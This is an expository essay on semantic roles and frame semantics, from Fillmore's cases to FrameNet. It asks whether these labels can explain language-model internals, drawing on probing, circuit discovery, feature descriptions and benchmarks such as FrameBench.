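# Semantic roles and frames as a vocabulary for explaining neural language models

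## Semantic roles, frames and the parts of a language model

Semantic roles and semantic frames are labels that linguists use to describe what a sentence is about. A semantic role, also called a thematic role, names the part that a participant plays in an event, such as Agent for whoever acts or Instrument for the thing they act with. A semantic frame names a type of situation, such as buying or giving, and has its own list of participants. Linguists created these labels to describe human languages, and computer scientists later trained programs to assign them to text automatically. Since about 2019, researchers have also looked inside neural language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, for anything that corresponds to an Agent or to a buying situation. If they find it, roles and frames could serve as an explanation vocabulary, a fixed set of labels for saying what the parts of a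 model represent or do. This would take more than labeling text correctly, because a label can fit a text without explaining anything about the model that processes it.

### One event, two sentences

*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) introduces semantic roles with the sentences "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John". John comes first in one and last in the other, the grammatical subject changes from John to Mary, and the second sentence adds "was" and "by". Both sentences describe the same event, in which John gives the book and Mary receives it.

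In linguistics, the predicate is the word that names the event, here "gave" or "given", and its arguments are the phrases that name the event's participants and circumstances. In both sentences John is the Agent, Mary the Recipient and the book the Theme, the thing moved or transferred. Semantic role labelling is the task of finding a predicate's arguments and giving each one its role, or working out who did what to whom. Pairs like this are useful for testing because a program that took the first noun for the Agent would succeed on the first sentence and fail on the second.

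### Fillmore's cases and frames

The modern debate starts with the American linguist Charles Fillmore and his 1968 paper *The Case for Case*. Fillmore proposed that a short list of "deep cases" could describe the arguments of any verb in any language. *FrameNet at 25* (Boas, Ruppenhofer and Baker, 2024) gives one of his examples: "The janitor will open the door with this key." Fillmore labelled the janitor Agentive, the door Objective and the key Instrumental. He defined these cases without reference to particular verbs, allowed each argument only one of them, and treated them as having no internal parts. Linguists were supposed to be able to predict from a verb's cases how its arguments would be arranged in a sentence.

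An undated teaching slide, *Roles suggested in linguistic work*, lists six of the 1968 cases with short definitions. Besides the three above, it includes the Dative (an animate being that the action affects), the Factitive (something that results from the action) and the Locative (where the action happens). Two of the definitions are already loose. The Instrumental covers any inanimate "force or object" with a causal part in the event, so it includes both the janitor's key and a gust of wind that blows the door open. The Objective covers whatever the other cases leave out.

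Objections accumulated during the 1970s. Nobody could say how finely to divide the cases, there were no agreed tests for telling them apart, and researchers found verbs whose arguments did not match the cases one to one. Fillmore gave up the short list, writing that "there were just too many things I could not account for." He compared himself to a man whose filing box marked "miscellaneous" holds more than all his other boxes.

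Fillmore replaced his cases with the frame. Lakoff (2014), in *Charles Fillmore, Discoverer of Frame Semantics, Dies in SF at 84*, dates the first paper on frame semantics to 1975 and a second version to 1976. In the best-known statement of the idea, *Frame Semantics*, Fillmore (1982) defined a frame as a system of concepts in which understanding any one concept requires understanding the whole structure. When one concept is mentioned, he wrote, "all of the others are automatically made available". For example, a reader who knows nothing about marriage, divorce law or money cannot understand the word "alimony", and no list of six cases captures that knowledge.

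The standard example of a frame is the commercial transaction. Its participant slots, called frame elements, are specific to that frame and include the Buyer, Seller, Goods and Money. "Buy", "sell", "pay", "cost" and "expensive" all evoke this situation but emphasize different parts of it. "Kim bought the book" mentions the Buyer and the Goods, while "Sascha sold the books" mentions the Seller and the Goods. Neither sentence mentions the Money, but a reader of either one knows that someone paid.

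A single verb can also evoke different frames. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) contrasts "He left the bank after talking with a friend" with "He left the bank at the age of sixty". He walks out of a building in the first sentence and quits a job in the second, where the reader has to infer that the bank was his employer. Labelling "he" as the Agent in both sentences would be defensible, but it would miss this difference.

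Lakoff, who worked with Fillmore in those years, calls frame semantics a much-elaborated version of the theory of cases, while Boas and colleagues say Fillmore abandoned that theory. The second description is more informative for anyone who wants to use the labels, because the inventory changed from a closed list to an open one that linguists extend situation by situation.

### Dowty's proto-roles

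David Dowty took a different way out in 1991. His quarrel was with the idea that a role is a category at all, with a sharp boundary that an argument falls inside or outside. In its place he put two clusters of properties, which Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, sets out as follows:

- Proto-Agent properties: the participant is involved of its own volition; it is sentient or perceives something; it causes an event or a change of state in another participant; it moves relative to another participant; and, more doubtfully, it exists independently of the event.
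- Proto-Patient properties: the participant changes state; it is an "incremental theme", something the event works through bit by bit, as mowing works through a lawn; another participant causally affects it; it stays still relative to another participant's movement; and, again doubtfully, it does not exist independently of the event.

An argument has a property if the verb's meaning guarantees that property in every context. The subject of "assassinate" has all the Proto-Agent properties and is an uncontroversial agent. The subject of "see" must be sentient but need not act on purpose or cause anything, so linguists often call it an Experiencer instead. The object of "frighten" has properties from both clusters because it is sentient and undergoes a change. On this account, the traditional role names are shorthand for recurring combinations of these properties. An Instrument, for example,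 causes and moves without being sentient.

Dowty proposed the Argument Selection Principle to explain which argument of a verb becomes its subject. The argument with the most Proto-Agent properties becomes the subject, and the one with the most Proto-Patient properties becomes the object. When the counts are roughly equal, either order is possible. This fits pairs such as "fear" and "frighten", which describe the same feeling but make the fearful person the subject and the object respectively. Properties also help with contrasts that all-or-nothing roles handle badly, such as the one between "Kim and Sandy hugged", where both act willingly, and "Kim hugged Sandy", where only Kim has to.

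Critics accept much of this but dispute the counting of properties. Dowty suspected that causation weighs more than the other Proto-Agent properties, and later linguists claimed that an argument with that property always becomes the subject, whatever the count. The properties also overlap, since nothing can have volition without sentience. Finally, the list omits possession, which matters for the example of John and Mary. Giving transfers possession, and one can give a house without moving or altering it, so several linguists have proposed adding a pair of possession properties for "give" and similar verbs.

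Proto-role properties are appealing for work on language models because they break a coarse question, such as whether a model represents the Agent role, into smaller ones. A model might represent which participants are sentient without representing anything that corresponds to Agent.

### Five ways to label a sentence

Researchers who study models rarely work from the theories directly. They need large amounts of labelled text, so they rely on annotation schemes, which settle the theoretical disputes in different ways.

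PropBank stays closest to grammar. Its annotators first pick a numbered sense of the verb, such as give.01, and then number the arguments from Arg0 to Arg5. Circumstances such as time and place get separate modifier labels. Arg0 and Arg1 correspond to Dowty's Proto-Agent and Proto-Patient, and PropBank's makers have tried to keep numbers consistent across similar verbs. The higher numbers have no fixed meaning. Arg2 of "give" is the recipient, while Arg2 of "buy" is the seller. The labels stay the same when a sentence changes from active to passive. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) labels the model as ARG1 and the engineers as ARG0 in "The model was fine-tuned by engineers", although the model is the subject.

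VerbNet groups verbs that share grammatical behaviour into classes, one of which contains "earn", "fetch" and "gain". VerbNet has about 30 roles, including Agent, Beneficiary and Instrument, and each role has the same definition for all verbs. Of the five schemes, it is the closest to what most people mean by semantic roles. It covers only verbs, and only their core arguments.

FrameNet applies Fillmore's idea of frames. Each frame has a definition, a set of words that evoke it and a set of core and peripheral frame elements. Peripheral elements such as Time, Place and Manner appear in almost every frame. In "Biden replaced Breyer with Jackson", the verb evokes the Replacing frame, with Biden as Agent, Breyer as Old and Jackson as New. Annotators also record core elements that a sentence leaves out. Of 95 annotated examples for the Agent of "replace", 58 have it as the subject and 37 omit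 it, mostly because a construction such as the passive allows the omission.

Semantic Proto-Roles turns Dowty's theory into a questionnaire. Annotators rate from 1 to 5 how likely it is that the participant an argument refers to acted by choice, was sentient, was destroyed, and so on. Kuznetsov and Gurevych describe a version with 11 properties. In "I saw a cat", the VerbNet label of "I" is Experiencer, and its rating for volition is 2. Reisinger and colleagues built the first such corpus in 2015. They dropped the incremental theme from Dowty's list of properties so that people without linguistic training could answer the questions, although it had figured prominently in theories of how verbs arrange their arguments.

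QA-SRL (question-answer driven semantic role labelling) represents roles with simple questions instead of technical labels. Annotators write questions about the verb, each beginning with a word such as "who", "what" or "when", and mark the phrase in the sentence that answers each one. Anyone who can read the sentence can do this, but two annotators may word the question for the same role differently, so researchers who want to compare roles across verbs have to match up the questions afterwards.

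The schemes apply to "John gave Mary a book" as follows. Annotators have not rated this made-up sentence, so the Semantic Proto-Roles entries are the ratings we would expect from the definitions of three of the properties.

| Scheme | gave | John | Mary | a book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | sense give.01 | Arg0 (giver) | Arg2 (entity given to) | Arg1 (thing given) |
| VerbNet | class give-13.1 | Agent | Recipient | Theme |
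| FrameNet | Giving frame | Donor | Recipient | Theme |
| Semantic Proto-Roles | no label | volition high, sentience high, changed possession low | volition uncertain, sentience high, changed possession low | volition low, sentience low, changed possession high |
| QA-SRL | no label | Who gave something? | Who did someone give something to? | What did someone give? |

The PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet labels stay the same in the passive version. The similarity between the VerbNet and FrameNet labels here is partly a coincidence. If John had sold Mary the book, he would still be an Agent in VerbNet but would become a Seller in FrameNet.

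Kuznetsov and Gurevych compare the schemes' practical strengths and weaknesses. PropBank labels are the easiest to predict because they follow the grammar, but for the same reason they add little meaning. FrameNet offers the richest description but has very many labels and gaps in its coverage. VerbNet falls between the two. The choice of scheme can change what researchers appear to find in a model.

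### How many roles are there?

The number of roles differs by orders of magnitude between inventories. The slide lists six cases from Fillmore and twelve roles that William Frawley proposed in 1992, with the remark that linguists agree on no common definitions. VerbNet has about 30 roles. Boas and colleagues count 1,224 frames and more than 10,000 frame elements in FrameNet. More than 13,000 word senses evoke 1,075 of those frames, and the other 149 exist only to link frames together. FrameNet also has more than 200,000 annotated instances in real sentences.

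That inventory is large but still incomplete. FrameNet's researchers work through the language frame by frame, so a common verb can go years without entries for its main senses. In 2005, Patrick Hanks and James Pustejovsky pointed out that the entries for "spoil" covered rotting meat and "spoiling for a fight", which together made up less than 3 per cent of the verb's uses in a large British corpus. The entries omitted spoiling a party and spoiling a child. Hanks later saw no good reason to think that the number of possible frames is finite.

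Boas and colleagues reply that this is an empirical question, which researchers can answer once they have covered every word sense in the corpus. They also grant that language keeps producing new senses and that fields such as sport and biomedicine need their own frames. That concession supports most of Hanks's argument. A final count may be possible for one corpus but looks unlikely for English. The inventory also won't grow quickly in the near future, since the Berkeley project, which began in 1997, appears to have paused, though sister projects in other languages continue. Baker, the Berkeley project manager, announced in *Berkeley FrameNet website moving out of ICSI* that colleagues in Brazil had taken over hosting the public site.

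The proto-role annotations also bear on this dispute. Levin reports that when Reisinger and colleagues looked at which properties occur together in their corpus, a few combinations turned up often and the vast majority only a handful of times. Supporters of short lists can point to the frequent combinations, which explain why Agent and Patient work so well on textbook sentences. But most of the rare combinations would need either a new role or a poor fit with an old one, which is a problem for any small closed set. Linguists have not agreed on a list of semantic roles, so anyone looking for them inside a language model has to start from a disputed one.

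### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and then revises these vectors in a series of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. In early layers the hidden state mostly reflects the word itself, and in later layers it reflects more of the surrounding sentence. BERT-base, which Google released in 2018 and researchers often use to study roles, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

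Each layer has two kinds of working parts. Attention heads move information between token positions. For every position *i*, a head computes a query vector *q*, and for every position *j* that it can draw on, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, all from the current hidden states. It compares the query with each key and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

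Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, applies another learned transformation, and adds the result to the hidden state at position *i*. If a head at "Mary" puts most of its weight on "gave", it adds information about the verb to the hidden state for "Mary". BERT-base has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in total, and researchers can inspect any head's attention weights or switch the head off.

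Thousands of feed-forward neurons in each layer do the rest of the computation, one position at a time. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the hidden state by its learned weights, sums them, and passes the total through a simple function that damps or blocks low values. It then adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the result. Because a neuron's input comes only from its own position, a neuron at "Mary" can respond to Mary's role in the giving only if attention has already brought in information about the verb.

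Each attention head and neuron adds to the hidden state, which is therefore a running total of all earlier contributions, apart from some rescaling. This lets experimenters remove or change one contribution and watch what happens to the rest. It also means that a role, if the model records one, may be stored in the same 768 numbers as the word's spelling, position and grammatical number, with no part of the vector reserved for it.

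The direction in which a model processes text limits what its hidden states can contain. BERT is an encoder whose attention heads draw on the whole sentence, both before and after each token. Its developers trained it mainly by hiding some words and having it predict them from the context on both sides. GPT models, like most current chatbots, process text from left to right. They are trained to predict the next token, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

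The difference is large for semantic roles. In "Mary was given a book by John", BERT's hidden state at "Mary" can reflect that she is the Recipient, because it can take in "was given". In a GPT-type model it cannot, in any layer, because it receives no information from later tokens. Even "given" does not settle her role, since the sentence could have continued "Mary was given to the care of an aunt", where she is not the Recipient. A left-to-right model has to store any information about Mary's role at a later token, so researchers have to look for it there.

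## What a label must do to explain a model

Suppose a left-to-right model reads "Mary was given a book by John. The person who has the book now is" and continues with "Mary". A researcher might explain this by saying that the model represents Mary as the Recipient. That could mean any of four things:

- The label fits the text. "Recipient" correctly describes Mary's part in the event.
- The label is readable. Someone with access to the model's hidden states could work out from them that Mary is the Recipient.
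- The model uses the information. It continues with "Mary" partly because its hidden states record who received the book.
- The label picks out a unit of the model's own computation. Some part of the model, such as an attention head or a group of neurons, handles Recipients as such, in this sentence and in others.

These claims need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse. We can use a label to explain the model's behavior only after showing that the model uses the information the label describes, and we can use it to name one of the model's parts only after finding that part.

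### One sentence, four kinds of evidence

Two annotators can test whether a label fits the sentence without using a model, by applying VerbNet's definitions and checking that they agree. A chatbot that labels Mary correctly on request has shown that it can do the annotators' task, but not whether anything like the label affected how it continued the text.

To test readability, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on hidden states from many other sentences and see whether it gives Mary the right label. In a left-to-right model they would take the hidden state from a token after "book", since the one at "Mary" comes too early. The usual way to define what the probe is looking for is mutual information:

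$$I(z; R) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

Here *H(z)* is the uncertainty about the label *z*, and *H(z | R)* is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state *R* is known. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent something. One of them is that *H(z) − H(z | R)* is above zero.

Finding information about a label in a model's hidden states is very weak evidence that the label explains the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a linguistic label as the sentence itself. The model computes them from the sentence, so they cannot add any information, and they lose none as long as different sentences produce different hidden states. By the same reasoning, they also contain information about whether the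 sentence has an even number of letters. A probe can usefully show how easily a label can be extracted, but this depends on the probe, so probing studies need controls for what the probe itself has learned.

To show that a model uses the information a label describes, an experimenter has to interfere with the model. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, calls probing fundamentally correlational and says it gives an upper bound on the information a model could be using. He cites a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues erased linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's hidden states and measured the damage to its predictions. Erasing information that a probe could read accurately did not always do much damage. In Mary's case, an experimenter would have to edit the hidden states so that they mark John as the Recipient, leave everything else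 alone, and see the continuation change from "Mary" to "John". The effect should also survive small changes in wording. Merely breaking the model would prove little. Yetman makes a comparison with someone who owns a map of Toronto but can only soak up spilled milk with it, and so is not using its information about the streets.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires information and use, and adds that a representation must be able to be wrong. In one of her made-up examples, a version of BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher proposes that it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, the hidden state should carry the wrong part of speech, and correcting it should make BERT accept the sentence. Researchers have passed this demanding test, though for a simpler label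 than Recipient. As Millière recounts, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) took cases where an older type of language model chose the wrong verb form, shifted its hidden states towards the correct grammatical number, and improved its accuracy.

A model can meet both philosophers' requirements without having a unit that matches the label. It could represent giving, sending and telling separately, or combine sentience with a change of possession, without ever forming a category of Recipients. Grammatical number is a similar case. Lasri and colleagues (2022), also in Millière's survey, found that erasing number information from BERT made its verb agreement worse, so BERT uses number. But BERT encodes the number of nouns and the number of verbs in different subspaces (sets of directions within the hidden states), so the grammarian's single label "plural" covers two different encodings.

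"Recipient" names a unit in a model only if some part of the model responds to Mary in "John gave Mary a book", "Mary was given a book" and "Sue sent Mary a letter", but stays inactive for "Mary was praised". A part that responded to Mary only in "Mary was given a book" and "Mary was praised" would be tracking passive subjects, even though its response to the first sentence is correct for a recipient.

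### The case for roles and frames

The best argument for role and frame labels is that they are defined before the experiment. VerbNet's definitions already determine which phrases are Recipients in sentences that no interpretability researcher has looked at. Anyone who says that an attention head handles Recipients is therefore making many predictions, some of which can fail. The people who created the labels were also describing language and had no stake in any model, so a match between label and model is a real finding.

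Semantic roles also apply across many sentences. "Recipient" can be used with "send" and "hand" as well as "give", in both the active and the passive. Researchers can therefore pool thousands of sentences, test a claim on verbs they left out, and compare models under the same label. They could not do this with a description tailored to one model's behaviour on one prompt.

Finally, roles are relational. Mary is a Recipient only in relation to a particular act of giving, and in the next clause she may be the Agent of something else. Any model that predicts text well has to track such relations somehow, because the words "John", "Mary" and "gave" lead to different continuations depending on who gave. A list of topics or word classes cannot express this difference.

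### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness is that FrameNet has no label for some common sentences, so an experimenter who relies on it may blame the model for FrameNet's omissions. But these gaps are visible, so researchers can count the sentences without a label, leave them out, and report results for the rest. PropBank and VerbNet also offer broader labels that do not depend on a separate frame for every situation.

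The disagreement over inventories is more serious. Without an agreed list of roles, "the model represents semantic roles" is not yet a definite claim. Supporters can answer that researchers could test several schemes on the same model and see which one matches best. I find this only partly convincing, because it weakens the argument that relies on the labels being fixed in advance. A researcher who tries five schemes has five chances of a match, and should say which one they expected to match best.

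Role labels describe events, so they can't explain how a model closes a bracket in a computer program, adds two numbers or keeps up a formal tone. A vocabulary can be useful without being complete, provided that claims based on it stay within its limits. But even if role labels fully explained how a model handles events, we wouldn't know how much of the model's behaviour that covered.

The hardest objection is that researchers will find only the categories they look for. A probe for Recipients gives a score for Recipients, but not for whatever category the model actually uses. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts and concludes that existing words are inadequate. It proposes new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want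 to teach machines. In its proof of concept, one new word controls the length of a model's answers and another makes them more varied. Both words concern properties of whole answers, which no role or frame could describe.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an even worse possibility, that some of a model's concepts could be "alien", meaning that nobody can effectively translate them into human terms. The paper conjectures that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour, and calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The whole field seems to depend on some version of this principle, but it gives role labels little support, because a concept can be understandable to people and still be missing from FrameNet. Relying on role labels requires the much narrower assumption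 that the model's concepts match those labels.

Researchers can partly answer this objection by testing a label against alternatives. If "Recipient" predicts the behaviour of part of a model better than "passive subject", "second person mentioned" and other plausible labels do, the finding reflects more than the researchers' choice of what to test. It also helps to report how much of the behaviour the label leaves unexplained. Neither step will reveal a category that nobody has thought of. To find one, researchers need descriptions that start from the model rather than from existing labels.

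Hewitt and colleagues also propose a standard for judging any vocabulary, old or new. A good word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey precise information. By that standard, VerbNet's roles look about right, while PropBank's higher-numbered arguments are reusable but imprecise, and many of FrameNet's frame elements are precise but hard to reuse.

### Descriptions written by a language model

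The main alternative to a fixed vocabulary is description in plain English. Researchers first break a model's hidden states into features, directions that are each active on some texts and not others. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features out of many, produce thousands of them. That is too many for people to read through, so researchers have a second language model, the explainer, write the descriptions.

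*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares two common methods for labelling a feature. In token-act-pair, the explainer receives the five texts that activate the feature most strongly, with a score from 0 to 10 beside each token, and must complete the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". In max-acts, it receives 20 short texts with the activating words marked and must describe what they have in common.

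An evaluator model then grades the description in three ways. It writes new texts from the description, and researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random texts do. It also reads existing texts and judges from the description which of them, or which words in them, activate the feature. Finally, researchers strengthen the feature or switch it off while the original model continues some random text, and the evaluator judges whether the description matches the effect. Only this last test, which they call faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on the model's output, since the others concern when the feature is active.

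Free text has no gaps in coverage and can describe code or tone as easily as giving and receiving, but it is less precise. One description in the study, for a feature that simply responds to "54", begins "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference". The wording is also unstable. When Boggust and colleagues gave the explainer different samples of text for the same feature, max-acts never produced the same description twice, and token-act-pair did so 12.2 per cent of the time. Two researchers with different descriptions can't easily tell whether they have found the same thing, but they can if both report "Recipient" under VerbNet's definition.

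### Semantic regexes

Boggust and colleagues try to combine the two approaches with a small formal language for describing features. They call its expressions semantic regexes, after the regular expressions that programmers use to search for patterns in text. It has three basic elements:

- A symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
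- A field matches a category of meaning, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Users can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict a pattern to a context. For example, `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".

The evaluation covered 100 features per layer from GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and from each of two sets of features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the explanations and evaluated them. The table shows the average scores for GPT-2 Small; higher is better. Clarity is the score on the test with newly written texts, and the next four columns give different scores for the judgements about existing texts.

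| Method | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token-act-pair | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| max-acts | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| semantic regex | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language, but across their three sets of features, regexes have lower average scores than the natural-language method max-acts in 17 of 18 comparisons and lead by 0.02 in the other. With a 5 per cent margin, their statistical tests established that regexes were no worse than natural language in five of the 18. The gaps are widest on purity and faithfulness, at 0.11 to 0.19. Some of the difference may come from the evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, which had to interpret the new language from a short description and sometimes did so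 incorrectly.

Semantic regexes have clearer advantages in brevity and consistency. The median semantic regex is 41 characters long, against 139 for a max-acts description, and repeated runs on the same feature gave an identical result 33.6 per cent of the time. In a study with 24 people who work in AI, participants read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. They did at least as well with semantic regexes on 9 of 12 features, although the researchers had picked features for which both descriptions were accurate. The structure of semantic regexes also allows comparisons across a whole model. Descriptions of features in later layers need more elements, and more of those elements are fields.

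This language cannot express a semantic role, because it has no element that ties an argument to its predicate. It can list some of the word orders in which a role appears. `[:field first name:][:symbol was given:]` would match "Mary was given a book", and `[:lexeme give:][:field first name:]` would match "gave Mary". But the first pattern also matches "Mary was given to the care of an aunt", where Mary is not a Recipient, and both fail when a few words come between the name and the verb. `[:field recipient:]` would not match "Mary", because a field covers words related in meaning, such as "beneficiary". A context would not single her out either, because it applies to everyone in the passage, including John.

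This omission may be evidence that individual features in these models rarely correspond to roles. Boggust and colleagues built the language by surveying thousands of features by hand and adding elements until they could describe everything they had examined, and they never needed an element for roles. But a survey of highlighted words is a poor way to notice a role, since a feature that tracked Recipients would activate on various names and pronouns with nothing obvious in common. The researchers expect to add elements as understanding grows, and one with a slot for the predicate would make it easier to tell whether features correspond to roles.

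### Labelled spans in circuits

Labels can also help researchers line up sentences for comparison, even if the labels correspond to nothing inside the model. This is useful for finding circuits, which are small sets of model parts and connections that carry out one behaviour. Automatic methods estimate how much the model's output would change if the signal along each connection came from a contrasting sentence, and build the circuit from the connections with the largest effects. Most of these methods treat a connection as equally relevant at every token position and add up its scores across positions.

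Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show two problems with combining a connection's effects across positions. A connection that raises the score at one position and lowers it at another can come out near zero, and a connection with a small effect at every position can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In a test on GPT-2 Small, cancellation alone changed 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of connections, compared with 3.9 per cent when only the sample of sentences changed.

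Scoring each position separately avoids both errors, but only if the third token means the same thing in every sentence. It doesn't when one sentence is about a "war" and the next about the "Black Plague". Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every sentence in a dataset into the same series of labelled spans, which they call a schema, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as "Subject". The score of a connection *e* between two spans is

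$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where *D* is the set of sentences, *f<sub>x</sub>(e)* is the set of token-level connections in sentence *x* that run between those two spans, and *g<sub>x</sub>* is the score of each one. The method adds up the scores within a sentence and averages them over all sentences.

The resulting circuits are much smaller for the same accuracy, measured as how often the circuit alone makes the same top prediction as the full model. In the first test, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. These sentences all have the same length, so no schema was necessary, and separating positions gave similar accuracy with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" (connections). With schemas, the circuits were also smaller for sentences of varying length in two other tasks,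 one about predicting names and one about gender bias, and in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Haklay and colleagues plot accuracy against circuit size for these tasks but give no single ratio.

They also compared ways of choosing the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some schemas from the sentences alone and others from sentences marked to show which tokens most affected the model under study. The schemas written with these marks generally gave better circuits, about as good as those from schemas that people had designed. In the task about years, the schema from text alone put all four digits of the starting year in one span. The schema written with the marks split them into the first two and the last two, as the human designers had. "Starting year" describes the text correctly, but it covered too long a span to explain the model well.

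Span labels of this kind are still far from semantic roles. They are defined for one dataset, and the spans must come in the same order in every sentence. Haklay and colleagues had to write separate schemas for name-prediction sentences that differed only in which of two people came first. "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John" could not share a schema with one span for the Agent and another for the Recipient, although linguists devised role labels for such pairs. Haklay and colleagues suggest that later work could stop requiring a fixed order. Researchers could then divide the same sentences by semantic role, grammatical function and word order, and see which division gives the smallest circuit for a given accuracy.

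## What models do when asked to label roles and frames

The easiest way to test a language model for roles and frames is to ask it questions and score the answers. This does not require access to hidden states, so it also works on commercial chatbots whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Models do much worse on tests that require the official FrameNet or PropBank labels than on tests that require them to tell two frames apart without naming either.

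### Telling frames apart

FrameBench, which Yano and Sasano released in 2026, doesn't use labels. Each item has two sentences that use the same verb in different frames, and a question in everyday language. In one item, the sentences are "I lost the guards in the crowd" and "I lost my wallet in the crowd", and the model has to pick every sentence in which someone is trying to follow the speaker. It can answer with the first sentence, the second, both or neither. Exactly one sentence is always right, and including "both" and "neither" as options makes a guess less likely to be correct.

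Yano and Sasano built the items from pairs of frames in the English and Japanese FrameNets that share a verb. They gave GPT-5 the definitions, core elements and example sentences of both frames, and it wrote a question and two sentences worded as similarly as possible, then a second pair with freer wording. Three native speakers answered the questions and rated the sentences. Yano and Sasano kept an item only if at least two speakers answered correctly and at least two found it acceptable, which left 599 items in English and 500 in Japanese. They tested each model on every pair in both orders and with five wordings of the prompt.

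The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models that reasoned in writing before answering. The "naming" columns are for a separate test, described below.

| | FrameBench, English | FrameBench, Japanese | Naming, English | Naming, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 96.3 | 94.9 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 78.3 |
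| Gemma 4 31B | 98.6 | 99.1 | 82.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.6 | 97.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.5 | 89.9 | 81.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 93.5 | 83.9 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3 | 60.7 | 68.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.3 | 24.2 | 41.0 | 39.3 |

The human scores are inflated because they come from the same people whose answers decided which items to keep, yet the large models still beat them. Small models fall short, and the smallest Qwen does no better than chance in Japanese. Written reasoning helps a lot. Without it, Qwen3.5-4B drops from 95.5 to 81.1 in English, and Qwen3.5-27B drops from 97.3 to 83.7 in Japanese. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 was released in August 2025, but scores on the English test are already so near the maximum that it can barely measure any improvement.

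GPT-5 might have an advantage on a test it wrote, so Yano and Sasano had Gemini 3.1 Pro write another 100 English items. Models did slightly better on items written by a model from their own family, with GPT-5 at 97.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 100, but the ranking hardly changed.

The better models rarely choose only the wrong sentence. More often they choose both, which is sometimes defensible. For example, one question is about sentences in which the speaker gets hurt, and the choices are "I grazed the wall with my knee" and "I grazed my knee on the wall". In FrameNet, the first evokes the Impact frame and only the second evokes Body_injury. The largest Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models chose both, which is reasonable because grazing a wall with a knee would probably hurt.

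FrameBench is good evidence that large models distinguish the situations that frames distinguish. It is weaker evidence for frames themselves, because a dictionary that lists two senses of "lose" also distinguishes the guards example from the wallet example, and it has no slots for participants.

### Naming the frame

For the naming test, Yano and Sasano gave models real sentences from the two FrameNets, with verbs from FrameBench. Given the names and definitions of two frames, a model had to choose one or answer that neither fitted. GPT-5 scored 84.0 in English, 15 points below its FrameBench score. Increasing model size also stopped helping at some point, since Qwen3.5-27B did no better than Qwen3.5-4B.

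Some of this gap comes from the test sentences. GPT-5 wrote the FrameBench items to bring out a contrast, and people then removed the unclear ones. Nobody filtered the naming test in this way or measured how well people do on it. The rest probably comes from the labels, because FrameNet draws finer distinctions than a reader needs. *Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?* (Chundru, Poddar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hurdle to a Syria-EU trade accord that was resolved "with agreement on a WMD clause". The candidate frames for "agreement" include Make_agreement_on_action, Be_in_agreement_on_action and Documents, but a reader can follow the story without knowing which to choose.

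Chundru and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, on choosing among the candidate frames for a word. With the best prompt, it chose correctly 83.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) raised this to 91.9 per cent, close to the 92.6 per cent of the best specialised system. Scores like these usually include words with only one possible frame, where a wrong choice is impossible. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (Devasier, Mediratta and Li, 2025) reports that the same specialised system scores 85.0 per cent on ambiguous words.

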